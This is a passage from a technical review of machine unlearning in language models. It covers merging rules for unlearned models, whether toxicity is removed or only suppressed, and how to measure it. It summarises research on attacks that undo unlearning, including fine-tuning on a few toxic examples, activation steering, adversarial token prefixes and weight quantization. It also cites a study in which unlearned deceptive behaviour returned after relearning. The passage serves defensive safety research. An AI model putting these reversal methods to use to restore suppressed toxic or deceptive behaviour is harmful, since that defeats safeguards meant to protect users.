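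The signs also agree far more often than they would by chance. With five runs on the car images, all five signs matched for about 44% of the trainable parameters, compared with 6% for random signs. With 30 runs, all 30 still matched for about 18%, while random signs would almost never all match.

The best evidence that the parameters without unanimous signs are mostly noise comes from adding the merged vectors instead of subtracting them. The averaged vector raised accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 87.2% but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 55.3%. The NegMerge vector raised accuracy on cars almost as much, to 87.1%, and reduced ImageNet accuracy only to 61.7%. The parameters with unanimous signs thus held nearly everything the runs had learned about cars, and the others mainly lowered ImageNet accuracy. The separation was less clean on textures, where NegMerge reached 76.3% and averaging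 reached 79.0%, though NegMerge again reduced ImageNet accuracy far less.

NegMerge beat the best single run by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points in each of seven collections of 6 to 64 runs. It also beat the best single run in a different task, where an image classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training data. For this task, they measured each model's average distance from a retrained model on four scores. The distance was 1.07 points for NegMerge, 1.62 for the best single run, 1.75 for averaging and 1.96 for TIES. Kim and colleagues expect the rule to work on language models too but did not test it on them.

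### One model that forgot too much and one that forgot too little

The comparison that favours TIES comes from a competition, SemEval-2025 Task 4. The organisers gave teams OLMo 7B, an open language model, and asked them to make it forget three kinds of text: invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and addresses, and real documents from its training data. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from Zhejiang University, which came second among 26 teams.

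Xu and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters on the same texts, using an objective with three terms. The first, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is a version of DPO that uses only rejected answers. Like gradient ascent, it lowers the probability of the forget texts, but its gradient fades once a text has become much less probable than it was under the original model. The other two terms protect the model's performance on the retain set. The runs differed only in batch size and in the weights of the terms, but one model forgot too much and the other too little. Xu and colleagues then merged the adapters with TIES.

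The competition's overall score is the average of three parts. The task score combines forgetting the forget set with answering correctly on the retain set. The second part is accuracy on MMLU. The third is a privacy score based on a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell from the model's probabilities whether a text was in the training data. The attack's AUC is the chance that a random forget text looks more familiar to the model than a random text it never saw. An AUC of 0.5 is ideal because the attacker can only guess. A much higher value means that the model still recognises the forget texts, and a much lower one that it finds them suspiciously improbable. The published figures fit the formula

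privacy score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

The results were:

| Model | Task score | AUC | Privacy score | MMLU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too much | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Forgot too little | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| Merged with TIES, organisers' data | 0.944 | – | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

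Nearly all of the improvement comes from the privacy score. Without it, the model that forgot too much averages 0.70 and the merged model 0.71. One model's AUC was far below 0.5 and the other's far above, and the merged model's happened to land almost exactly in the middle. The result also depended on the trim setting. Xu and colleagues tried keeping 60%, 80% and 100% of the entries and found that 60% led to too much forgetting and 100% to too little. The merged model's privacy score fell from 0.997 in the local test to 0.048 on the organisers' data, about the same as the over-forgetting model's local score.

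They also compared merging methods, by overall score on their local data:

| Merging method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| TIES | 0.806 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.561 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.558 |
| DARE-linear | 0.440 |
| Linear | 0.244 |

Magnitude pruning drops small changes without electing signs, and the two DARE methods first drop changes at random. The gap between TIES and the next two methods may mean little. A model with the same task and MMLU scores as the TIES merge, but an AUC of 0.13, would also have an overall score of 0.561. The privacy score alone can't explain the failure of linear merging, because the TIES merge would have scored 0.473 even with a privacy score of zero. Linear merging probably failed because averaging shrank both adapters' changes until the model no longer forgot enough. Xu and colleagues don't report a linear merge with a larger multiplier, which would have tested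 this.

The merged model had a serious fault that the competition's scores did not reflect. When asked for the email address of a person in the forget set, it repeated the digit 6 endlessly, and it did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 general knowledge questions fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeating a digit was an easy way to reduce the training loss, since the biographies are full of numbers and the objective includes no alternative text for the model to produce. The damage barely affected the model's MMLU score, probably because MMLU is multiple-choice, like most of the benchmarks that did not detect SPUNGE's loss in mathematics.

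### Why the rankings disagree

The effect of TIES depends on how many runs are merged. When two models disagree about a parameter, TIES keeps the larger of the two changes at full size. The over-forgetting adapter probably had the larger changes in many places, which would explain why the merged model's task score, 0.939, is so close to that adapter's 0.968. With 30 runs that differ only by chance, keeping the larger changes mostly preserves random variation.

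The two papers also treat the size of the merged change differently. Kim and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, so TIES gained nothing from producing a bigger change than averaging. In the competition entry, the linear merge may have failed only because of the size of its change. Finally, a method does best on the CLIP tests by forgetting as much as possible for a given loss of accuracy elsewhere, while it gets the best privacy score by stopping halfway between two extremes.

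The CLIP comparison is the better test of a merging rule because it covers eight datasets and three models and roughly equalises the damage. The competition entry has the advantage of using a language model, but it tested only one pair of adapters, with a score that changed completely on new data. Together they give little reason to think that TIES is especially suited to unlearning, and neither shows how it compares when the runs have different forget sets.

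### Conflicts between repeated runs and between types

The three models from the TIES example show how much depends on the source of a conflict:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| NegMerge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

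NegMerge keeps only the fourth parameter's change, which it sets to the average of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.6. It drops Model 2's change of 0.8 to the second parameter because Model 1's change there, −0.1, has the opposite sign.

This may be right if the three models are repeated runs on the same insults. Model 2's large change didn't recur in the other runs, so it is probably noise. But if Model 2 unlearned insults against women while the other two unlearned insults against other groups, there is no reason to expect the change to recur, and the 0.8 may be what stops the model from insulting women.

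NegMerge's rule, which keeps only the parameters where all task vectors have the same sign, would also keep very few parameters in SPUNGE. Five task vectors with random signs all agree at only 6% of the parameters. This rises to about 24% if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.35 and the entries are normally distributed. With LoRA, the signs would be close to random unless every adapter started from the same A matrix.

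NegMerge would keep only the part common to all types, which probably accounts for much of SPUNGE's effect. Comparing it with TIES would be a useful test. If keeping only the parameters whose changes have the same sign in every model reduced toxicity as much as TIES did, the parts specific to each type would hardly matter.

An engineer could also use the two rules in sequence. NegMerge would first merge several runs on each type, removing much of the noise within that type, and TIES would then combine the resulting vectors. With five runs for each of five types, this would take about five times as much training as SPUNGE. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kadhe and colleagues tried this combination. SIFT-Masks avoids sign conflicts altogether by fixing the signs in advance, but this restricts what each model can learn.

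### Whether merging dilutes unlearning

Merging can also erase much of what only one model has learned, as happened with the Wikipedia adapters. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, demonstrated this with BERT, a small language model from Google. They trained six copies to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and taught each a different artificial shortcut. For one copy, the presence of a made-up token indicated the answer, and for another, the order of two such tokens did. Each copy learned its shortcut to an accuracy above 95%.

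When Zaman and colleagues averaged the six copies, accuracy on the shortcuts fell to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly. A single model trained on all six datasets together kept most of the shortcuts. In a further test, two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging them preserved the shared shortcut, with a small loss, and mostly erased the other two.

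They propose averaging models as a way to remove unwanted behaviour without any unlearning. They used a set of tweets to train one classifier with a gender bias and another with an age bias. Averaging the two classifiers reduced the biases by up to 68% without reducing performance on the classification task. Averaging fine-tuned language models also reduced memorisation of their training data.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They added a small patch to each image, and the patch's colour, or its pattern of black and white pixels, revealed the correct class. Models trained with either kind of patch could use it to identify the class with more than 98.5% accuracy. As they moved the weights from a model trained with one kind towards a model trained with the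 other, this ability faded quickly, and most abruptly when the two models had been trained in parallel, as in SPUNGE. When both models had learned the same kind of patch, the ability lasted all the way from one to the other.

All of SPUNGE's models inherit toxicity from the same base model, so averaging would not remove it in this way. If one of five models has unlearned hostility towards Muslims, the other four may still have most of it. By the logic of *Fuse to Forget*, averaging should then preserve the hostility, which most of the models share, and erase the unlearning, which is specific to one. Zaman and colleagues suggest that this is why methods such as TIES have to amplify each model's contribution.

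A small experiment with CLIP shows that unlearning can survive a merge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, made three copies of the model that had each forgotten one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image set, and then merged them. Accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent, was:

| Model | Ship | Airplane | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
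| Forgot ship | 0.0 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Forgot airplane | 60.5 | 0.0 | 72.3 |
| Forgot cat | 51.5 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| Merge of the ship and airplane models | 10.0 | 10.0 | 58.4 |
| Merge of all three | 5.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

The merged models forgot every class that any of their component models had forgotten, although two of the three component models could still recognise each of those classes. Average accuracy on the seven other classes fell from 71.1% to 66.4% in the model merged from all three, about the same as in the separate models.

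Merging weakened the forgetting, raising accuracy from zero to as much as 10%. But random guessing among ten classes also gives 10%, so a model that scores 0% is avoiding the right answer. Merging could therefore undo some of the separate models' forgetting without raising accuracy above chance, but a SPUNGE run that still leaves some toxicity has no such margin.

Another of their tests measures how much dilution forgetting can take. Zhang and colleagues averaged a model that had forgotten airplanes with the original model, in different proportions:

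| Share of the unlearning change kept | Accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 35% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 68.8% |

The original model scored about 69%, so keeping a tenth of the change removed essentially none of the ability, while keeping a third removed most of it. Plain averaging of three models whose changes are at right angles keeps a third of each change, which fits the success of the three-way merge. Averaging five keeps a fifth, which is between 10% and 30%, the range in which the forgetting disappears. If unlearning toxicity behaved similarly, averaging SPUNGE's five models without a larger multiplier would be risky unless their changes had a lot in common.

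### Dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", reduces conflicts between models without examining the changes at all. For each parameter, it sets the change to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p:

τ̂(p) = 0 with probability p, otherwise τ(p) / (1 − p)

where the p in brackets denotes the parameter. At a drop rate of 90%, a change of 0.6 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 6.0 the tenth time, so its average is still 0.6. DARE-linear then adds the thinned vectors, and DARE-TIES elects signs first.

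*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reports that the method has little effect on a fine-tuned model. Even after DARE had removed 90% of the changes, the activations in every layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the original fine-tuned model. Dropping changes without rescaling the others usually gave worse results, especially at high drop rates. Each activation is a sum over thousands of parameters, most of whose value comes from the unchanged base weights, so the random errors from dropping and rescaling have little effect on the total.

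After DARE drops 90% of each model's changes, the models rarely change the same parameter. With five models and random signs, this cuts the share of parameters with a sign conflict from 94% to 4%. DARE also works with RMU, which leaves many parameters unchanged, because DARE drops a fixed share of only the changes that exist.

But fewer conflicts don't necessarily make a better merge. Because DARE preserves the average size of every change, adding thinned vectors should give roughly the same result as adding the complete ones, plus some noise. The four-adapter merge of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Audit Before You Merge* bears this out:

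| Merging method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No merge | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Sum of the adapters | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| DARE, dropping half | 62.2% | 45.7% |
| Half the sum | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES, keeping half | 71.2% | 54.3% |

DARE was barely better than the plain sum, and multiplying the sum by 0.5 protected the model about as well as TIES did. None of the adapters clearly improved the GSM8K score on its own, so methods that change the model less tend to do better on this test. For unlearning, the results give some evidence about the damage to general ability, but they don't measure how much the model would forget under each method.

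### Large comparisons on language models

Larger studies of merging also measure skills instead of unlearning. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 64 billion parameters, with two to eight models per merge. They compared TIES, which the lead researcher had introduced, with averaging, DARE-TIES and task arithmetic, which adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by λ. Larger models were easier to merge, and at the largest sizes all four methods performed very similarly.

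Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, studied merging with models that nobody had trained for that purpose. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 12 fine-tuned versions from the web, merged random selections with six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than one percentage point on average. TIES scored very close to the base model.

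The settings may explain much of this. Hitit and colleagues used λ = 1 for task arithmetic but λ = 0.1 for TIES, and kept only the largest 10% of changes. They also describe TIES as dividing by the total number of models, not just the number that agree. With these settings, a change that only one of 12 models makes would shrink to 1/120 of its size. They chose the settings in preliminary tests, so a stronger TIES merge presumably did worse on their benchmarks. In unlearning, a merge that stays this close to the base model would leave the toxicity in place.

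*MergeBench* (2025) also considers the strength of the merge. It compares eight methods on Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, and finds that changing fewer parameters and scaling the changes well both help a merged model keep the base model's abilities.

No single merging method is best in every case. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained for code, mathematics, several languages or answering with retrieved documents. Linear merging gave the best result for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, which avoids the shrinking of the weights that averaging causes.

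Bolton and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the best merging method from measurements such as the similarity of the two models' weights and outputs. On average, the merges it chose closed 65.0% of the gap between a model from another field and a specialist, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. The predictor also worked on models with 111 billion parameters without being retrained. Training a similar predictor for unlearning would require many merged models whose forgetting had been measured.

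With only five models to merge, an engineer can try several merging rules. Kim and colleagues took 12 seconds to merge 30 copies of CLIP by averaging, 37 seconds with NegMerge and about two minutes with TIES. Most of the work would be testing each merged model for every type of toxicity and for the abilities it should keep.

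## Whether the toxicity is removed or only suppressed

A toxicity rate describes what a model wrote in one test. After unlearning, an engineer might claim only that the model writes toxic text less often on the test prompts. A stronger claim is that this holds for other prompts too, and the strongest is that the ability to write toxic text is gone from the model's weights.

An accurate classifier and a comparison with the base model are enough to check the claim about the test prompts. Checking the claim about other prompts requires prompts from other sources, including some designed to bring the toxicity back. Researchers can't settle the claim about weights from outputs alone. They have to look inside the model or modify it, for example by fine-tuning it briefly on toxic text and measuring how fast the toxicity returns.

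Kadhe and colleagues' results support the claim about test prompts. Their implicit/explicit experiment, which uses prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, gives some support to the claim about other prompts. They report no tampering tests in the main text.

### Toxic vectors that stay in place

The best-known evidence about the weights concerns preference training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They concentrated on the MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which make up a large part of every layer. Given a token's activation x, an MLP block adds to it

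MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i · x) · v_i

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The key vector k_i determines which activations the neuron responds to. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds the value vector v_i. If v_i points towards the model's internal vectors for certain words, the neuron makes those words more probable.

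To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 labeled comments and picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these clearly promoted insults or profanity. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Throughout the model, weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. To check this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. Without any further training, this change to seven of the model's 98,304 neurons raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly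 above the original, and left perplexity unchanged. The close match with the original score depends on the factor of 10, but the model evidently still had the parts it needed to write toxic text.

Later work has confirmed that the vectors remain but revised the account of how DPO avoids them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quieting these neurons.

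The rest of the reduction in toxicity comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the activations away from the toxicity direction, and the others moved them towards it. Yang and colleagues transferred only the shifts away from toxicity, which reduced toxicity more than DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. A large effect was to be expected, because they selected the neurons whose shifts were helpful. Still, the result makes it unlikely that deleting a few neurons would remove toxicity. Atil and colleagues found that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer, which supports the same conclusion.

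Unlearning doesn't have to work like DPO, but the settings in SPUNGE limit which weights it could have changed. On Zephyr, TVN adapted only attention matrices and RMU only layers 5 to 7, so neither version of SPUNGE could have altered the value vectors in the later layers. If some of those vectors are toxic, as in GPT-2, both versions must work by changing what reaches them. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted matrices include MLP weights, so TVN could have altered the toxic vectors themselves, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

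A model needs some representation of a slur to explain why the word is offensive, so a vector that promotes slurs doesn't prove that the model is toxic. Tampering tests are more informative because they measure how easily the toxic behaviour comes back.

### Relearning from a few examples

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran such tests on toxicity itself. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on ten toxic examples from the forget set and measured toxicity again on the hard openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The base models' scores were 0.513 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.486 for Gemma 2B:

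| Method | GPT-2 Medium, unlearned | After ten toxic examples | Gemma 2B, unlearned | After ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |

On GPT-2, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples undid 29% of the toxicity reduction from REPO, about half of that from DPO and NPO, and two thirds of that from RMU. On Gemma, it left the RMU model more toxic than the base model. However, training on toxic text can make any model more toxic, so part of each increase may be newly learned rather than suppressed toxicity returning. Fine-tuning the base model on the same ten examples would help separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include this.

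Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples had little effect. It raised the score of the DPO model on Gemma by 0.06, as much as the ten toxic examples did, and changed the other scores in the table by at most 0.015.

Two other attacks leave the weights unchanged. The first calculates the average difference between the unlearned and base models' activations and removes that direction while the model runs. This raised the RMU score on GPT-2 from 0.363 to 0.525, undoing the unlearning completely. RMU may be especially vulnerable to this attack because it pushes all toxic text towards the same vector. The second searches for a string of tokens that, placed before a prompt, makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the base model's. It raised the DPO score on GPT-2 from 0.224 to 0.660 but left the REPO score at 0.208. Neither attack raised any of these four scores on Gemma by more than 0.033,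 so the results on one small model don't predict those on another.

Results are similar for newer models. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, removed a tendency to give abusive answers about animals from Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model for ten passes on 371 other abusive examples. The standard unlearning methods had worked well before this fine-tuning, which completely reversed their effect.

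Sondej and colleagues attribute the failure to where the methods change the model. They found the 50 directions in which activations vary most on the forget set, here text about hazardous biology. These directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on ordinary text, so they mostly represent general content. Within the directions they analysed, a fine-tuning attack made 34% of its weight change in these 50, and the standard unlearning methods made 33–41%. Both therefore change the same shared parts of the model, which would explain why unlearning damages other abilities and is easy to reverse.

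RepSelect suppresses the dominant directions before each update and makes only about 6% of its change in those directions. After the attack, it still reduced the probability per token of the abusive answers by 13%. Sondej and colleagues note that this compounds to a factor of about 1,000 over an answer of 50 tokens, since 0.87^50 is about 0.001. But that factor applies to one particular answer, and the model can be abusive in many other words. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the attack raised the probability of the abusive answers from 0.090 to 0.183, so much of the unlearning was lost there too.

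They also report that models unlearned for longer forgot more at first but relearned more easily. If this holds for other methods, the second pass over the data in SPUNGE's RMU runs could have lowered the toxicity rate while making the toxicity easier to relearn.

None of these studies tests an attack on TVN, but the way TVN works suggests that it would be easy to undo. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on toxic text would probably add back something close to the task vector that TVN subtracted, returning the weights most of the way to the base model. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found this pattern in models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with NPO. The unlearning vector pointed away from the fine-tuning vector, and later fine-tuning turned the model's overall weight change back toward the fine-tuning direction.

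### No such test on merged unlearned models

Nobody seems to have published a relearning test on a model made by merging several unlearned models. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports the closest result, for a model that had unlearned deceptive behaviour through a single adapter added permanently to the base weights. After relearning from ten examples, the model behaved deceptively in 2.2% of cases in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 examples, it did so in 88.3% of cases. Adding the adapter to the weights slightly delayed relearning compared with attacking the separate adapter, but did not prevent it.

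Merging several models could make the unlearning harder or easier to reverse. TIES keeps large changes that only one model made, so an attacker might need texts about every group to reverse them all. But if most of the unlearning is common to all groups, texts about one group could bring back hostility towards the rest. Fine-tuning the SPUNGE model on a few toxic texts about one group, such as women, and measuring toxicity towards each of the others would test this. Repeating the test on the jointly unlearned model would show whether splitting makes a difference.

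### Rounding the weights

Forgotten material can also return without any training. To save memory, people often store a model's weights with fewer bits, a process called quantization. A simple version divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight. Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With four bits, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, they become about 0.319 and 0.338, so most of it survives.

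Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how rounding the weights affects models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protect general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. They attribute the increase to the low learning rates used to protect general ability, which leave the unlearned weights very close to the original ones.

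Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that small changes alone are not a full explanation. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, raising them all by 2% of the gap between points pushes about 2% of them over a boundary. Each of these moves by the whole gap, so the average change is the same as before rounding. Something must therefore concentrate the changes where rounding erases them.

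They found the cause in the training software. Many unlearning programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. For a weight near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006, so the program rounds away an update of 0.00001, and does so again at every later step. For a weight near 0.001, the gap is about 0.000008, so the program keeps the same update. In widely used programs, 83–95% of the weights never changed during unlearning. Those that did change were mostly close to zero, and some four-bit formats round such weights to zero or nearly zero.

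Yuan and Yuan then changed only how the program rounds after each update. With stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average, small updates add up. In models that had unlearned news articles, the amount of text that returned after four-bit rounding fell by 92%, from 24.9 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent weakness of unlearning methods was therefore a fault in their implementation. Stochastic rounding can make a model forget too much unless the engineer adjusts the learning rate.

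SPUNGE may be less vulnerable to this problem than the methods in these tests. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that unlearning with LoRA survives four-bit rounding better than unlearning with full fine-tuning, partly because LoRA tolerates higher learning rates and so makes larger changes. Kadhe and colleagues used LoRA for TVN, and their learning rate in the separate Zephyr runs is within the range Abitante and colleagues recommend.

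RMU's unlearning also seems to persist after four-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four scores for how much of the forgotten text remains in a model, using the same news and book datasets. After rounding, all four scores fell for RMU, while all four rose for NPO with a retain term, one of them by 49 points. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces another method that works on activations, also reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits.

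These rounding studies cover knowledge and memorised text, not toxicity, and none seems to include a merge of several unlearned models. The merging rule could matter, because plain averaging shrinks the changes made by unlearning, and rounding would erase these more easily than the changes TIES keeps at full size. Rounding SPUNGE's merged model to four bits and measuring its toxicity rate again would take little work, and many users would run the model in that form.

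### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

If the old weights are the problem, one solution is to train a new model without them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (June 2025) tests this with distillation, which trains the new model (the student) to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing one (the teacher).

The research team pretrained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, aiming to remove the Korean later. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design trained only on the English. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text.

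Next, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, on removing multiplication and division, gave the same result. Two models can therefore behave identically on ordinary tests while one still has a hidden ability, so even a toxicity rate of zero would not show that the toxicity had been removed from the weights.

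No oracle exists in practice, so the team also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students again resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as the oracle. Results depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less with RMU, which left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it should have kept, compared with 80% for another method.

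Training a new model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the old model to discard. With a larger α, the student resists relearning better but needs more training to recover its other abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

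The method also made unlearning more durable on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, with hazardous knowledge as the target. But the student's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. The team suspects the cause was too little training, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

An engineer could use a SPUNGE model as the teacher, because distillation requires only its outputs. This would lose one of SPUNGE's main advantages, since training a few small adapters takes far less compute than distilling a whole model. The student would also inherit the teacher's faults. If the teacher has lost most of its ability in mathematics, as Llama did in the implicit/explicit experiment, a student that imitates it closely will probably be no better at mathematics.

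### What one classifier can show

SPUNGE's main experiment used ToxiGen at every stage, from the forget set to the classifier. A model could therefore score well by avoiding only the kind of sentence that GPT-3 wrote for ToxiGen, and a classifier trained on such sentences might miss hostility in another style.

Classifier errors matter more as toxicity falls. If p is the true share of toxic completions, s the share of these that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless completions that it wrongly flags, then

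measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic outputs (s) and 2% of non-toxic ones (f). Llama's measured rates of 4.26% after joint TVN and 2.96% with SPUNGE would then correspond to true rates of 2.9% and 1.2%, and SPUNGE's relative advantage would be nearly 60% rather than the measured 30%. With other error rates, the advantage could be smaller. A second classifier trained on different data would help show how much the results depend on the first, especially if it ranked the methods differently.

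Existing studies already allow a rough comparison. Three papers scored GPT-2 Medium on the same 1,199 hard openings, before and after DPO:

| Study | Classifier | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Perspective API | 0.453 | 0.208 | 54% |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Perspective API | 0.513 | 0.224 | 56% |
| Yang and colleagues | Detoxify | 0.545 | 0.210 | 61% |

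The relative reductions agree fairly well, but the absolute scores differ even between the two studies that used the same classifier, perhaps because they generated the text differently or the service changed between studies. Comparing a new model's score with one from an older paper is therefore unreliable.

Perspective API is also due to end after 2026, according to Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Researchers will still have the openings in RealToxicityPrompts and their published scores, but they won't be able to score new completions the same way. A classifier with downloadable weights, such as Detoxify, avoids this problem because anyone can run the same version years later.

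Human ratings are the best check on any classifier, but a small sample isn't enough to compare rates of 4.26% and 2.96% reliably. With 300 completions from each model, the expected difference would be only about four completions. It would be more efficient to have people rate every completion the classifier flagged and a random sample of those it passed, without knowing which model wrote them. This would give separate estimates of the classifier's false positives and false negatives for each model, which are needed because unlearning can change these errors. In 2021, a DeepMind team led by Johannes Welbl found that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about texts with high toxicity scores.

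The way a model generates text also affects the result. Kadhe and colleagues used greedy output, which always takes the most probable next token. If a single choice between two tokens decides whether the model produces an insult, and unlearning lowers the insult's probability from 60% to 40%, greedy output goes from always toxic to never toxic. A user who samples would still get the insult 40% of the time. If unlearning instead lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, greedy output remains toxic and doesn't reflect the improvement. Yuan and Yuan found that the text that returned after rounding amounted to 24.9 points with greedy output but 15.4 with sampling. For toxicity, drawing 25 samples per prompt, as Gehman and colleagues did, would show both the average rate and how often a user would see at least one toxic answer.

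Changing the prompt can matter just as much. Sondej and colleagues put five abusive examples before each question about animals. The base model then gave the abusive answers a probability of 0.200 per token, compared with 0.178 for the model unlearned with RMU and 0.145 for NPO, so neither method gave much protection. A method based on gradient ascent lowered the probability to 0.020, and RepSelect lowered it to 0.013.

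### Ordinary talk about the targeted groups

A model can stop generating insults about a group by no longer generating any text about that group. This would harm people in the group in a new way, because the model would answer questions about their religion, health or history worse than questions about anyone else's.

A toxicity classifier could score a model as less toxic just because it names minority groups less often. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless completions that name a minority group and no other harmless completions. If 80% of a model's completions name a group before unlearning and 20% do afterwards, the measured toxicity rate would fall from 4% to 1% even if the model had never written anything toxic.

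Earlier detoxification methods caused related damage. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues tested several of them on GPT-2 and found that perplexity on harmless text rose more for African American English than for English associated with white speakers, and more for text that mentions minority identities. They traced the problem to the training data, where dialect words and group names appear disproportionately often in comments labeled toxic. Welbl's team also found that detoxification made models worse at predicting texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects.

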